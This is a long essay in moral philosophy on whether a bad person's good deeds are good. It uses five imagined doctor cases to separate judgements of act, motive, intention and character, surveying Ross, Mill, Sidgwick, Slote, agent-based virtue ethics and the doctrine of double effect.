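# Whether a wrongdoer's good deeds are good: judging the person and judging the act

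## The question and the ways of judging a good deed

A doctor who saves a patient's life seems to have done a good deed. People become less sure when they learn that the doctor cared only about the money, hated the patient, or has murdered others. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether such facts spoil the deed, often starting from the question of whether all of a bad person's good deeds are bad too. The ancient Stoics' answer was close to yes. Most people would say no, though many would still object to naming a hospital wing after the murderer.

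A doctor who saves a life can still be at fault in different ways, as five cases show. In each, the patient is dying, the treatment works, and the patient lives. The paid doctor acts only for the fee and would have gone home without it. The spiteful doctor loathes her patient and gives him the correct treatment while hoping it will fail. The torturer's doctor revives a prisoner so that the interrogators can torture him again. The murderer doctor has killed other patients but saves this one out of compassion. The thieving doctor has had an honest career and badly wants her patient to live, but she gives him a drug she stole from another patient who needed it.

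### Five questions about one deed

Whether these doctors did something good has no single answer, partly because the word "good" can apply to an act in different respects. G. H. von Wright pointed out, in lectures that the Gifford Archives publish, that knives can be excellent as knives and generals as generals, but acts cannot be excellent as acts. Anyone who calls an act good therefore has to say in what respect. A surgeon's stitching, for instance, can be good as stitching whatever the surgeon's aim.

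Five further questions are moral. Was the act permissible, meaning not wrong to do? Did it do good, in the sense that someone ended up better off? Was the motive good? Does the agent earn credit for the act? (Philosophers speak of moral worth when an agent earns credit for a right act because of his reasons for doing it.) Is the agent a good person?

People move between judging an act and judging its motive without noticing. Crisp's *The Right and the Morally Good* goes paragraph by paragraph through the 1930 chapter in which the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross tried to separate the two. Ross's example is a man who pays a debt purely from fear of the law. Some people say he did what was right, and others deny it because they see no moral value in the payment. Ross suspected that many of those who deny it had confused "right" with "morally good". He argued that the terms differ in meaning because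 "he is a morally good man" makes sense and "he is a right man" does not. Ross applies "right" to the thing done and "morally good" to the motive, so in his view "the doing of a right act may be a morally bad action". Crisp doubts that the meanings of words are the best way to find out what people have reason to do. His doubt is reasonable, because someone could accept that the words differ and still insist that only well-meant acts are right.

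Hurka (2010), in *Right Act, Virtuous Motive*, borrows from Henry Sidgwick the example of a prosecutor who brings a case out of personal malice. The prosecution may still be right, because it takes a criminal off the streets and deters others. Hurka also describes a wrong act done from an admirable motive, in which a prosecutor with good evidence and a sincere wish to protect the public prosecutes someone who is in fact innocent.

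"Doing good" is also ambiguous. The Roman Stoic Seneca, in *On Benefits*, says that enemies sometimes help us by accident, as when a man aims a blow at someone and hits that person's enemy instead. Seneca thinks this may be a service but is not a benefit, because a benefit requires goodwill in the giver. In his terms, the spiteful doctor does her patient only a service. The plain sense of "doing good" is doing someone a service.

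These are the answers to the questions for each of the five doctors. "Open" means that philosophers disagree or the facts could go either way, and a dash means that the story does not settle the point.

| | Permissible? | Did good? | Good motive? | Earns credit? | Good person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid doctor | yes | yes | no | no | – |
| Spiteful doctor | open | yes | no | no | – |
| Torturer's doctor | no | open | – | no | – |
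| Murderer doctor | yes | yes | yes | open | no |
| Thieving doctor | no | open | yes | open | – |

No two columns of the table match, and the most contested cell is whether the spiteful doctor acts permissibly. In *Intention and Permissibility*, a pair of papers by T. M. Scanlon and Jonathan Dancy, Scanlon discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of a doctor who dislikes her dying patient and gives him a lethal dose of painkiller with relish. Thomson calls this a bad motive but does not conclude that the patient must wait for a different doctor. She treats whether the act is permissible as a separate question from whether it shows the doctor to be a bad person. Barbara Herman disagrees. According to a Pomona College course page on her reply to Scanlon, she thinks people are obligated to have good motives, which leaves room to say that the spiteful doctor does wrong.

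The thieving doctor saves one patient and leaves another without medicine, so whether she did good on the whole depends on what happened to the other patient. Her motive was good but limited. Spielthenner (2005), in *What Makes Actions Morally Good?*, describes a person who acts only to make someone happy and is indifferent to the harm this will do to two others. He argues that nothing is wrong with the motive she has, but that the act is still morally bad because she lacks another motive she ought to have.

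### Intention, motive, character and record

There is a dash under the torturer's doctor's motive because the story gives his intention but not his motive. An intention is what the agent means to bring about, as an end or as a means to one. A motive is the desire or concern that makes him want to bring it about. In Spielthenner's example, A puts poison in B's coffee intending to kill B, and his motive may be the hope of inheriting B's money. The torturer's doctor intends the torture to continue. He may want this out of cruelty, out of loyalty to the regime, or because the regime is holding his children.

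A famous earlier case like his comes from J. Llewellyn Davies, a clergyman whom John Stuart Mill answers in *Utilitarianism*. Davies imagined a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him. The tyrant pulls the man out in order to inflict worse tortures on him. Davies took this to show that the rightness of a rescue depends very much on its motive. Mill replied that Davies had confused motive with intention. He argued that the tyrant's rescue is a different act from a rescue out of kindness, because it is the first step of something far more atrocious than letting the man drown. Mill held that a motive that doesn't change the act doesn't affect its morality, though it greatly affects what we should think of the agent, especially if it points to a lasting disposition. Scanlon disputes Mill's view of intention, and Herman disputes his view of motive.

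Scanlon distinguishes the strict sense of "intention" from a looser one. In the loose sense, a person does intentionally whatever she knows she is doing. In the strict sense, her intention includes only what she saw as a reason for acting. Broad's *Analysis of Some Ethical Concepts* (1928) is closer to the loose sense, defining an agent's "total intention" as the whole course of events that he expects to follow from his choice and prefers to the alternatives. The strict sense is the one that matters for the doctors. The thieving doctor knows that another patient will go without, but that is not part of why she acts. The spiteful doctor is harder to classify. If she would have given the same treatment to a patient she liked, she hopes for this man's death but does not intend it. If she chose the treatment for its chance of killing him, she intends his death.

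Motives can also be mixed, which is why the paid doctor has to act *only* for the fee. Most doctors want both the fee and the patient's survival. Broad removes the motives one at a time and asks whether the agent would still have acted. The motive is mixed if each wish would have been enough alone, or if neither would have been. If exactly one would have been enough, Broad calls the motive unmixed, even though the other wish was present. So a doctor who feels a little pity, but would have come for the fee alone and not for pity alone, still belongs with the paid doctor.

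Character is a person's lasting dispositions to feel, choose and act. Spielthenner distinguishes it from motive by comparing two explanations. "He is saving money to buy a car" gives a motive, and "he is saving money because he is thrifty" gives a trait. A person can have the motive without the trait, since even an extravagant man sometimes wants to save. The murderer doctor's compassion this evening is a motive, which doesn't settle whether he is a compassionate man. Hurka says that philosophers in the Aristotelian tradition count a passing motive as virtuous only if it comes from a virtuous trait. He himself thinks that the passing state is more basic and that a trait is just a disposition to be in such states.

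A record, finally, is what a person has done on other occasions. It is evidence of character but not the same thing, since someone with a terrible record may have changed, and someone with a clean one may never have been tempted. A record is also evidence of motive. A nurse who knew about the doctor's murders would be right to be alarmed at finding him alone with a patient, and to keep watching. Her suspicion is about his intentions. If they turn out to be harmless, his record gives her no separate reason to think the rescue bad.

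### Saving a patient, and this saving of this patient

Saving a patient is a kind of act, which any number of doctors can do on any number of days. The spiteful doctor's saving of this man tonight is an action, a particular doing of that act that happens only once. Crisp credits the distinction to David Wiggins and illustrates it with an occasion when both of them cleaned their teeth after lunch. They performed the same act, but Crisp's cleaning and Wiggins's were different actions.

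Sandis (2017), in *The Doing and the Deed*, applies the distinction between a deed and the doing of it to motives. Two donors give the same sum to a charity for battery hens, one to rescue hens and the other to impress a man called Simon. They did the same thing, so it can hardly be right when one does it and wrong when the other does. But the second donor's doing of it was showing off, and Sandis is willing to say that she did the right thing but did not act well. Similarly, if a person believes something true for very bad reasons, one can criticise his believing it without criticising the belief. Sandis thinks that some long-running disputes about whether motives matter begin to dissolve once the parties say whether they are judging the deed or the doing of it.

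It may not always be possible to judge an act apart from its intention, because some kinds of act are partly defined by the intention behind them. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, imagines someone who, purely to humiliate you, truthfully announces in front of your friends that you entered a talent competition and were thrown out in the preliminary round. Without that intention, the announcement would not be a deliberate humiliation. By contrast, a doctor can save a patient with almost any intention.

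### Three claims

People who say that a bad person's good deed is really bad may be making any of three claims. The *character claim* is that the deed is bad because the person is bad or has done wrong elsewhere. The *motive claim* is that it is bad because the person did it from a bad motive or with a bad intention. The *connection claim* is that it is bad because the person used the means a particular wrong provided, or did the deed to further that wrong or cover it up.

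It is possible to hold any one of these claims and reject the other two. Only the character claim counts against the murderer doctor, who acts from compassion and whose rescue has nothing to do with his killings. If the spiteful doctor has a spotless record and a grudge against just this one patient, only the motive claim counts against her. The thieving doctor means well and has done nothing wrong apart from the theft, so only the connection claim counts against her. Both the motive and connection claims count against the torturer's doctor, since his intention is bad and he revives the man for the sake of a further wrong. Small changes to a story can change which claims apply. If the murderer doctor cures people to keep up the reputation that lets him go on killing, the connection claim counts against him as well.

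How strong each claim is depends on which column of the table "bad" refers to. The motive claim is close to a truism if it means that the spiteful doctor earns no credit, but very contentious if it means that she should not have given the treatment. The character claim varies in the same way. Lillehammer explains Scanlon's position with the example of a Mafioso who occasionally pays for his meal to show off. He gives no thought to what he owes his host, and the payment shows the host no respect, but he only has to pay to act permissibly. Someone who calls the payment "bad" may be right that it shows no respect, but is wrong if they mean that the Mafioso should not have paid.

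Because the question is about each deed of a bad person, a single good deed would refute the character claim. It would not refute a claim about most of his deeds, or about how far to trust them. The murderer doctor's rescue looks like such a deed. He meant well, he used the hospital's own drugs, the patient went home, and no killing depended on it. If the rescue is good, the character claim is false in its universal form, even if everything else he did was bad. Anyone defending the claim has to find something wrong with the rescue that comes from the man alone, as the Stoics tried to do. The rescue doesn't refute the motive claim or the connection claim, because neither implies that it was bad. Refuting the motive claim would take a deed that is good despite the malice behind it, and the spiteful doctor's treatment is the obvious candidate.

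## Whether a bad motive makes a right act wrong

The spiteful doctor is a counterexample to the motive claim only if she was right to give the treatment, despite what she hoped for. John Stuart Mill would have said that she was. In *Utilitarianism* he wrote that a man who saves another from drowning does what is morally right, whether he acts from duty or in the hope of payment. Likewise, he thought that a man who betrays a friend commits a crime, even if he does it to help another friend to whom he owes more.

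Mill was answering critics who found utilitarianism, the theory that acts are right to the extent that they promote happiness, too demanding. They complained that nobody can always act from a wish to serve society. Mill replied that they had confused the rule of action with the motive for it. Ethics sets out people's duties but doesn't require them to do everything from a feeling of duty. He reckoned that people do 99 percent of things from other motives, and rightly, as long as duty doesn't forbid the acts. On this view, the paid doctor is not unusual.

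### Davies's tyrant

J. Llewellyn Davies used his story of the tyrant, who rescues an enemy in order to torture him, to object to Mill's sentence about the drowning man. He also gave an example with a good motive, in which a man betrays a trust he accepted from a friend because carrying it out would fatally injure the friend or someone close to him. Davies asked whether a utilitarian must call this as much a crime as a betrayal from the meanest of motives.

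Mill replied that Davies had confused motive with intention. This reply depends on what each rescuer wills to do. The tyrant wills to pull the man out of the water and then torture him. A kind rescuer wills no such sequence, though a spectator could not tell the two apart until they reached the shore. The footnote does not discuss the betrayed trust, but the same distinction covers it, since a man who breaks a trust to save his friend from ruin wills something different from a man who breaks it for money.

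The distinction works well for the case of the torturer's doctor. Because he intends the prisoner's revival to lead to more torture, he does wrong whether he acts from cruelty or from fear for his children. The fear changes how harshly we should judge him, as most people would want.

The paid doctor is a harder case. He too has a plan with later stages, in which the patient recovers and pays the bill. If the tyrant's intention includes his plan to torture, the doctor's includes his plan to collect a fee. Yet Mill treats the hope of payment as a motive. Sidgwick points out in *Methods of Ethics* that people use "motive" both for the consequence an agent desired and for the desire itself. The doctor's motive is the fee in the first sense and his wish for it in the second. Mill's footnote treats a motive as a feeling, but when he describes the man who betrays his friend, he speaks of the man's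 "object", which is a consequence.

Mill can accept that the fee is part of what the doctor intends. The paid doctor and a kind doctor then intend slightly different things, but the difference is harmless because sending a bill wrongs nobody. On this reading, an ulterior purpose makes an act wrong only when the purpose is itself a wrong, which gives Mill the verdicts he wanted. It also leaves him a clear class of mere motives, those that make no difference to what the agent plans to do. If the spiteful doctor would give the same drug in the same dose to a patient she liked, her plan is the same as a kind doctor's.

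The tyrant case remains puzzling. The best thing he could do is pull his enemy out and let him go, and the worst is to pull him out and torture him, but both begin with the same rescue. If he dropped dead on the beach, he would only have saved a man from drowning. Mill's reply assumes that a later wrong can make the earlier step wrong. That is a claim about intention, on which defenders of double effect (the doctrine that it can matter whether an agent intends a harm or only foresees it) disagree with Scanlon. It does not support the claim that a bad motive makes an act wrong in the case of the spiteful doctor or the paid one.

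### Ross's arguments that duty never includes a motive

Mill argued, mostly by example, that motives do not make acts right or wrong. W. D. Ross tried to prove it by arguing that our duty is always to do certain things and never to do them from a certain motive. Crisp examines two arguments in his commentary on Ross's 1930 chapter.

One argument starts from the principle that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do what he cannot do. A person cannot immediately summon a motive or make it move him. He can cultivate one by directing his attention or by acting in ways that make it more likely to arise, but that only helps on a later occasion. So he cannot have a duty now to act from a motive he lacks. Ross developed this argument in *The General Nature of What Is Right*, a chapter of his 1939 book *The Foundations of Ethics*. He says that acting from love means thinking that an act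 would promote someone's welfare, desiring that welfare, and doing the act because of that thought and desire. Nobody has immediate control over what he thinks or desires, so duty can govern only the act. It is fair to tell the paid doctor to treat his patient before morning, but not to tell him to care about the patient by then.

Crisp objects that some people already have the motive. The murderer doctor feels compassion, so why shouldn't it be his duty to act from it? Ross had addressed this kind of case in 1939, saying that such a person ought to do what his compassion prompts him to do. Compassion already influences him, whereas a duty concerns what he is to do next, and the treatment is his duty because he thinks it will help the patient. Henry Sidgwick had reached a similar conclusion by introspection. When two motives prompted him to exactly the same action, he found that he could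 not make one of them produce it and exclude the other. If he was right, nobody can choose to fulfil a duty to act from the better of two motives.

Another objection is to the principle that ought implies can. Crisp reports Philip Stratton-Lake's worry about someone who makes a promise and then, through his own fault, makes it impossible to keep. He still seems to be under the obligation. Crisp replies for Ross that we can blame the man for disabling himself, which he could have avoided. But Crisp admits that people would also blame him now for not keeping the promise, and concludes that the principle is controversial. Suppose the paid doctor has spent thirty years training himself not to care about patients. We can certainly blame him for that, but it is harder to say whether his indifference tonight also breaches a duty he has tonight. Ross's argument settles that question only for those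 who accept the principle.

Ross's other argument concerns the sense of duty, which he and Kant both ranked as the highest motive. Suppose a man's duty is to pay a debt from the sense of duty. To act from that motive is to act from the thought that some act is one's duty, so he needs to know which act that is. If he thinks his duty is just to pay the debt, he is wrong, because on this theory his duty is to pay it *from the sense of duty*. If he instead thinks his duty is to pay the debt from the sense of duty, his thought includes the sense of duty, which must again be the thought that some act is his duty. The same problem then arises for that thought, and however many times he corrects it, the innermost thought is just that he ought to pay. Ross concluded that the duty is to pay, and that the motive is no part of it.

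Crisp is not persuaded. "I ought to pay" and "I ought to pay from the sense of duty" contradict each other only if each is meant as a complete account of what the man ought to do. A Kantian can say that the complete account is that he ought to pay from duty, and that the thought that moves him is true but incomplete. Crisp compares the Kantian to a virtue theorist who holds that we ought to help people out of concern for them, but who would not want helpers to be thinking about that requirement.

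L. A. Reid, a contemporary of Ross's, proposed that the man has a duty to pay and also a duty to summon up his sense of duty as he pays. Ross replied that if the sense of duty does not already move the man, he cannot choose that it should, and if it does, he has nothing left to choose. Here Ross is again relying on the argument from "ought implies can". He also has to rely on it alone for every other motive, because the regress arises only for the sense of duty. So his case rests mainly on the claim that we cannot choose our motives.

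Ross added two considerations in 1939 that do not depend on the regress and are easier to accept. First, someone who sincerely asks which of two acts is his duty intends to do whichever one it is, because it is his duty. His motive will be the same either way, so it cannot be what makes one act his duty and the other not. Second, people trying to find out their duty look at whom an act would help or hurt and at what they have promised. They also check their motives, but Ross thought they do so as a precaution, since someone who badly wants a thing is apt to talk himself into thinking it his duty. He read an old story about Plato this way. Plato is said to have told a slave who had misbehaved, "I should have punished you, if I had not been angry." Ross supposed that Plato distrusted his own judgement while angry, not that the anger would have made a deserved punishment wrong.

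### Oysters and mixed motives

H. W. B. Joseph, Ross's contemporary at Oxford, thought that an act cannot be separated from its motive in the way Ross needed. He described three men who each eat a plate of oysters. One likes them, one hates them but does not want to hurt his host's feelings, and one wants to stop a neighbour he dislikes from having a second helping. Joseph counted these as three different acts, the first indifferent, the second kind and the third spiteful, rather than three instances of the same act.

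Ross agreed that the three acts differ in moral goodness. He also thought they were all instances of the same general act, eating a plate of oysters, which can be right or wrong whatever the motive. Every act has a motive, but we can still judge the act alone, just as every object has a shape, but we can say how big it is without mentioning its shape.

Ross then offered a test. You can do something that will give many people a great deal of pleasure and a man you dislike a little pain, knowing that you would act partly from benevolence and partly from malice. Or you can do something that will give those people much less pleasure and the man no pain, acting from benevolence alone. If motives helped to make acts right, you would have to weigh the purer motive against the lost pleasure. Ross thought that nobody does this. People ask which act will do the most good to others, unless something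 like a promise is involved. He seems to be right, and someone who gave up the larger benefit to keep his motives pure would look rather self-absorbed.

Ross held that a man who paid his debts all his life from selfishness, and told the truth only to keep up a reputation for truthfulness, would have neglected one of his most important duties, that of cultivating the sense of duty. This was his reply to the objection that his view makes duty too easy by implying that such a man has done everything morality asks. The paid doctor, likewise, did his duty to the patient but over the years failed in this other duty. Ross also accepted that each of the selfish man's payments was morally worthless. He even denied that a right act has any intrinsic value, as Orsi recounts in *David Ross, Ideal Utilitarianism, and the Intrinsic Value of Acts*. Ross's example is again the payment of a debt, which in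 itself adds nothing to the sum of values in the universe. Any intrinsic value comes from the motive. So Ross could agree with much of what people feel about the paid doctor, as long as they did not call the treatment wrong.

### The malicious prosecutor and the egoist

Sidgwick's prosecutor, who brings a sound case out of malice, is a harder test than the paid doctor because his motive is worse. Sidgwick thought common sense condemns only one kind of motive outright, deliberate malevolence, and he doubted whether it condemns even that in every form, since people speak of righteous indignation. He called motives like the doctor's "seductive", a word he borrowed from Jeremy Bentham, because they often lead people to do forbidden things, though they are legitimate within limits.

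The case of the malicious prosecutor also comes from Bentham. Sidgwick agreed that the prosecutor has a duty to get rid of his malice if he can. But nobody can always suppress a strong emotion, and it is especially hard while doing what the emotion urges. If prosecuting is clearly his duty, and nobody else can do it as properly, Sidgwick thought it would be absurd to say that he should not prosecute because he cannot suppress his malice. He can still control how he prosecutes. Malice may tempt him to take an unfair advantage or to humiliate the accused with studied insults, and he ought to resist, since these would be separate acts with their own victims.

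Sidgwick's condition that nobody else can do the job as properly is important. If a colleague could take the case, the prosecutor probably ought to hand it over, because his malice makes him more likely to be unfair. For the same reason, the spiteful doctor should call a colleague if one is available.

Derek Parfit made a similar point with two selfish men. Parfit (2017) describes an egoist whose policy is to do whatever is best for himself. The egoist keeps his promises and pays his debts to protect his reputation, and he saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward. Parfit says that these acts have no moral worth but are not wrong. He was criticising Kant, who tested acts by the policies behind them. Parfit objects that a policy like the egoist's leads to wrong acts on some occasions and good ones on others, so it cannot settle whether a particular act is wrong. *On What Matters* (2011)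 describes a gangster who regards other people as mere means. When the gangster buys coffee, he treats the seller as he would treat a vending machine, and he would rob him if it were worth the trouble. But he pays, and Parfit says that he does nothing wrong in buying the coffee, even though his attitude to the seller is wrong.

The same reasoning gives a practical argument against the motive claim. If the paid doctor's motive makes it wrong for him to treat the patient, he ought not to treat the patient from that motive. He has no better motive tonight and cannot acquire one before the patient dies, so he ought to stay at home, which hardly anyone would accept.

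A defender of the motive claim can reply that treating the patient for the money and letting him die are both wrong, though letting him die is much worse. The doctor ought to go *and* to care, and since he won't care, whatever he does is wrong. But the doctor still has to decide whether to go, and the defender will surely tell him to. She will also agree that the nurse was right to telephone him. Calling the treatment "wrong" then gives nobody a reason against it and only criticizes the doctor.

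### The case for judging acts by their motives

David Hume thought that when we judge an act morally, we are judging the person who did it. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) he wrote that when we praise actions we "regard only the motives that produced them", and that we take the actions as signs of something in the person's mind. As evidence, he noted that if we blame a man for failing to do something and then learn that he wanted to do it but circumstances prevented him, we withdraw the blame and think as well of him as if he had done it. Hume also said that we blame a father who neglects his child because the neglect shows that he lacks natural affection.

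Hume also noticed a circle similar to Ross's regress. If an act is virtuous only because of a virtuous motive, the first motive cannot be the wish to do a virtuous act, since the act must already be virtuous before anyone can want to do it for that reason. Ross responded to this difficulty by removing motives from duty, while Hume kept them and concluded that human nature must first supply some other motive, such as a parent's affection.

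Mill could agree with nearly everything Hume says about praise, since he also thought that the motive greatly affects what we should think of the agent. To get from Hume's premise to the motive claim, one must add that an act's being right *consists* in its coming from a motive we admire. Ross's contemporary G. C. Field offered a reason for a view of this kind. He argued that no type of act is always wrong, since even a lie may sometimes be right, whereas motives such as cruelty and hatred are always bad. He therefore started from the badness of motives and said that hurting people tends to be wrong because of its special connection with cruelty.

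Ross replied that the sense of duty, the highest motive, already involves recognizing that some acts are right, so it cannot be what makes them right. Field's own example of cruelty raises another doubt, since it is hard to see what would be bad about desiring other people's pain if the pain did not matter. Hurka builds an account of virtue on this thought. He says that pleasure is good and pain is bad, that virtue consists in loving what is good and hating what is bad, and that vice consists in the reverse.

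Hurka's account also explains why the motive claim is tempting. A woman who cares 30 per cent more about her own good than about anyone else's will choose nine units of good for herself over ten for another person. On Hurka's assumption that the right act is the one that does most good, she acts wrongly. If the choice is between seven for herself and ten for the other person, she will choose the ten and act rightly. The more selfish she is, the more often she will act wrongly. Bad motives and wrong acts therefore usually go together, though neither is defined by the other. Hurka compares this to the way smokers may drink more than non-smokers because both habits come from a fondness for parties. This link is enough to explain why the spiteful doctor worries us, even if she did the right thing on this occasion.

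### Slote's principle

Mill wrote that no known ethical standard makes an act good or bad because a good or a bad man does it. The American philosopher Michael Slote proposed a theory fairly close to such a standard in *Morals from Motives* (2001). In his "agent-based" theory, the moral status of acts derives entirely from the motives, traits and inner life of the people who do them. *Agent-based theories of right action* (Cox, 2006) contrasts this with Aristotle's view of fairness. Aristotle's fair-minded judge is good at seeing which outcome would be fair, so the fairness of outcomes comes before the virtue, which consists partly in recognising it. In Slote's theory, no moral fact of that kind comes before the motive.

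Slote holds that an act is right if and only if it comes from a good motive, or at least not from a bad one, and wrong if it comes from a bad one. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Morals from Motives* gives his examples of bad motivation as "malice or indifference to humanity". The murderer doctor, who acts from compassion, therefore acts rightly. The paid doctor seems to act wrongly, since he would have gone home if there had been no fee, which looks like indifference. The spiteful doctor's case depends on why she gives the correct treatment. If she gives it out of professional habit and merely hopes that it will fail, her malice doesn't motivate the treatment. If she gives it because the drug sometimes kills, she acts wrongly.

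One attraction of Slote's theory is that it explains why people tend to feel that a surgeon who was careful and kind did not act wrongly just because her patient died. Luck has no effect on her motives. The theory also fits much ordinary moral talk, as when we say that it was wrong to speak to someone like that even though every word was true.

Ramon Das produced the counterexample that most later writers discuss. A man is dating a woman with a young child. The child falls into a swimming pool, and the man dives in and saves it. He cares nothing for the child and only wants to impress the mother so that she will sleep with him. Most people would say he did the right thing, but Slote's principle implies that he did wrong.

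Fink reports in *Acting with Good Intentions* that Slote replied to the charge that his theory leaves bad people unable to act rightly. Slote argued that even a thoroughly malevolent person who sees someone he could hurt can hold back. Holding back would not express his malevolence, so it would not be wrong. This reply works for acts that a person ought not to do anyway, but it works badly for the poolside rescuer. Fink points out that the rescuer's bad motive is his only motive for saving the child, so if he resists it, the child drowns.

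The malicious prosecutor is in the same position, since dropping the case would let a guilty man go free. An agent-based theorist can explain why dropping it is also wrong: it would show too little concern for the public. But then the prosecutor does wrong whatever he chooses, which conflicts with a principle Slote wanted to keep, that people can always do what they ought. Fink adds a case from Daniel Doviak in which a wicked man will hurt an innocent person out of malice unless the fear of prison stops him. If fear for oneself is also a bad motive, the wicked man cannot act rightly even by leaving the victim alone.

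In *Rightness and Goodness in Agent-based Virtue Ethics* (2011), Liezl van Zyl argues that Slote has not given an account of right action, if "right" is used in its strict sense of permissible or obligatory. This would explain why the theory sounds plausible in some cases and dreadful in others. "He acted badly in saving the child" is true of the rescuer if it criticises the way he did it, and Ross would have accepted it. Slote's principle fails only as an answer to whether he should have dived in.

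### What a virtuous person would do

Rosalind Hursthouse's version of virtue ethics gives the right verdict in the pool case. On her view an act is right if it is what a virtuous person would do in the circumstances. A virtuous man would have dived in, so the rescuer did the right thing, and so did the paid doctor. So Hursthouse gives up the claim that a bad motive makes an act impermissible, but keeps the idea that virtue defines right action. Hurka objects with the opposite case, his well-meaning prosecutor of an innocent man. Hursthouse and Slote both have to call this prosecution right, because the motive is virtuous, and Hurka thinks it plainly wrong. A defender could answer that the prosecutor acted as well as anyone could have on the evidence he had. Every moral theory faces the question of whether "right" should depend on the evidence or on the facts.

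Cox's objection applies to both Slote and Hursthouse. He holds that if it is right for someone to do a thing, there must be a morally permissible way to reason from what makes it right to the conclusion that she should do it. Otherwise a theory would forbid people to think accurately about right and wrong when they most need to. Suppose a mother sees her child in danger and, following Slote's principle, asks herself whether a rescue would adequately express the fact that she is a caring parent. Cox calls this moral narcissism. A caring parent thinks about the child, so the mother's reasoning is bad by the theory's own standard, even though it accurately identifies what would make the rescue right. Hursthouse's principle has much the same problem, because the mother would ask whether her behaviour would match a caring person's, and a caring person would not be thinking about that.

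Slote anticipated this kind of complaint. He describes a woman deciding whether her gravely ill mother should have heroic surgery, and sees nothing odd in her asking which choice would best express her care. To answer, she has to consider her mother's condition and prospects, so looking inward "doubles back" on the world. Cox thinks the question seems innocent only because we hear it as shorthand for many thoughts about the other person. On an agent-based theory it cannot be shorthand, since the mother's needs do nothing by themselves to make the choice right.

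Cox illustrates this with an invented couple in seventeenth-century New England, Alma and Quincy Hazzard. After repeated dreams of an angel and much prayer and consultation, they come to believe that they must kill their son Jack to save his soul, and they do it out of love. An agent-based theorist can insist that they acted rightly given everything they believed, and Cox admits that merely disagreeing with her leads to a stalemate. So he looks at their reasoning. They asked what would be best for Jack, as caring parents do. On the agent-based theory, they should have asked what would best express their care, as though the only thing at stake were what sort of parents they were.

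Not everyone will accept Cox's principle about reasoning. He concedes that a theory can guide people indirectly, and some consequentialists think we will do more good if we don't try to calculate it. But his point about what caring people think is useful even without the principle. When the murderer doctor acts from compassion, he treats the patient because the patient is dying and he can help. The paid doctor faces the same patient with the same need. If that need is a good reason for a compassionate doctor to act, it is hard to see how it could stop being a reason for a greedy one, even though he ignores it.

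### Repairs to the agent-based theory

In 2016 J. P. Walsh proposed a repair that separates *expressing* a motive from *realising* it. A motive is realised when what it aims at comes about. A man who wants to lose weight realises his motive if he loses it, even if he goes to the gym less often than he intended. On Walsh's account, an act is right if it realises one of the agent's praiseworthy motives and wrong if it realises a blameworthy one. Saving the child expresses the rescuer's wish to manipulate the mother but does not realise it. Only sleeping with her would realise it, so sleeping with her is the wrong act. To show that the rescue is positively right, Walsh supposes that the man also has a lesser but decent motive, the wish to spare the mother pain, which the rescue realises.

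*Assessing Recent Agent-Based Approaches to Right Action (and More)* (2020) points out that the man may have no such wish. He may save the child only because it is the best way to get what he wants, and manipulative people are good at that sort of thing. This already answers a question Walsh could ask in reply, which is why a man with no decency would save anyone. Giving the man a decent motive would not answer the objection, because it changes the example.

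The malicious prosecutor seems to raise a further difficulty for Walsh. The repair works in the pool case because the rescuer's bad aim lies beyond the rescue itself, but it helps less the more closely a right act matches what the malicious person wants. The prosecutor wants the man punished, and a successful prosecution brings that about directly. He achieves his malicious aim by doing his duty, so on Walsh's account the prosecution is wrong, or both right and wrong if he also cares about the public.

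Doviak's 2011 version gives each virtue that someone expresses in acting a score between 0 and 1, and each vice a score between 0 and −1. A donor who shows 0.5 of benevolence and −0.4 of unhealthy pride scores 0.1 in total. The right act is the one with the highest total among those open to the agent. The rescuer by the pool scores badly for saving the child out of lust, but he would score worse for letting the child drown and pursuing the mother anyway, so he ought to save the child. The wicked man ought to leave his victim alone, even if he does so only out of fear, because that is the least deplorable thing he can do.

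The same 2020 critic objects that the rescuer might have been able to save the child out of a slightly less deplorable motive, such as self-righteousness. That would score higher, so the rescue he actually made would be wrong on Doviak's theory. Doviak has a good answer, which comes from Ross and Sidgwick. If people cannot choose their motives, saving the child out of self-righteousness is not one of the man's options. The critic's other example is Larry, who is going to steal out of either envy or boredom. Boredom scores higher, so Doviak's theory makes it right for Larry to steal out of boredom. The critic has to assume that Larry cannot refrain from stealing, which is open to doubt. A man set on stealing can usually still stay at home, and on Doviak's theory that would then be the right thing to do.

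Even so, Doviak gets the right answer about the pool indirectly. On Doviak's account, the rescue is right because leaving the child to drown would be so callous. It would be callous because the child's life is at stake and the man could save it, and Ross would have appealed to those facts directly.

Fink himself proposes replacing motives with intentions. He says we act *from* a motive and *with* an intention, and that we can choose our intentions even when we cannot choose our desires, as when someone decides to do a thing he does not want to do. If a situation calls for benevolence, the right thing is to act with the ultimate intention of meeting the other person's need. Fink thinks a man who feels nothing for the child can still form that intention, though he grants that it is a difficult question whether people can act on an intention that none of their desires supports. His proposal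 does not require the paid doctor to start caring by midnight. But the doctor in the story intends the cure only as a means to the fee, so he still does not meet Fink's condition for a right act, even though the patient would have no reason to send him away.

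## Whether a bad intention makes an act impermissible

Mill answered Davies by granting that an intention, unlike a motive, can make an act wrong. The best-known account of when it does is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. If so, two people can make the same movements with the same results, and only one of them acts permissibly. Many philosophers find this hard to believe. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, estimates that the doctrine went from consensus to minority view among moral philosophers in about forty years, but he thinks the arguments against it are weaker than its critics suppose.

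### Double effect and two doses of morphine

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who asked whether it is lawful to kill an attacker in self-defence. Aquinas replied that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. A man may aim at saving his own life and kill his attacker in doing so, as long as he uses no more violence than he needs. In 1949 Joseph Mangan set out four conditions for doing something that will have both a good effect and a bad one:

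1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

Suppose that a dying patient is in such pain that death would be better for him, and that only a lethal dose of morphine will stop the pain. One doctor injects it to stop the pain, knowing that the patient will die. Another injects the same dose in order to kill him, because his death will end the pain. The first doctor meets all four conditions. The second fails the second condition, because she intends the death, and the third, because she brings about the relief by means of it. So the first acts permissibly and the second does not, although the patient, the drug and the outcome are the same. (The example is artificial. As the encyclopedia points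 out, it is a mistake to think that relieving pain with opioids tends to hasten death.)

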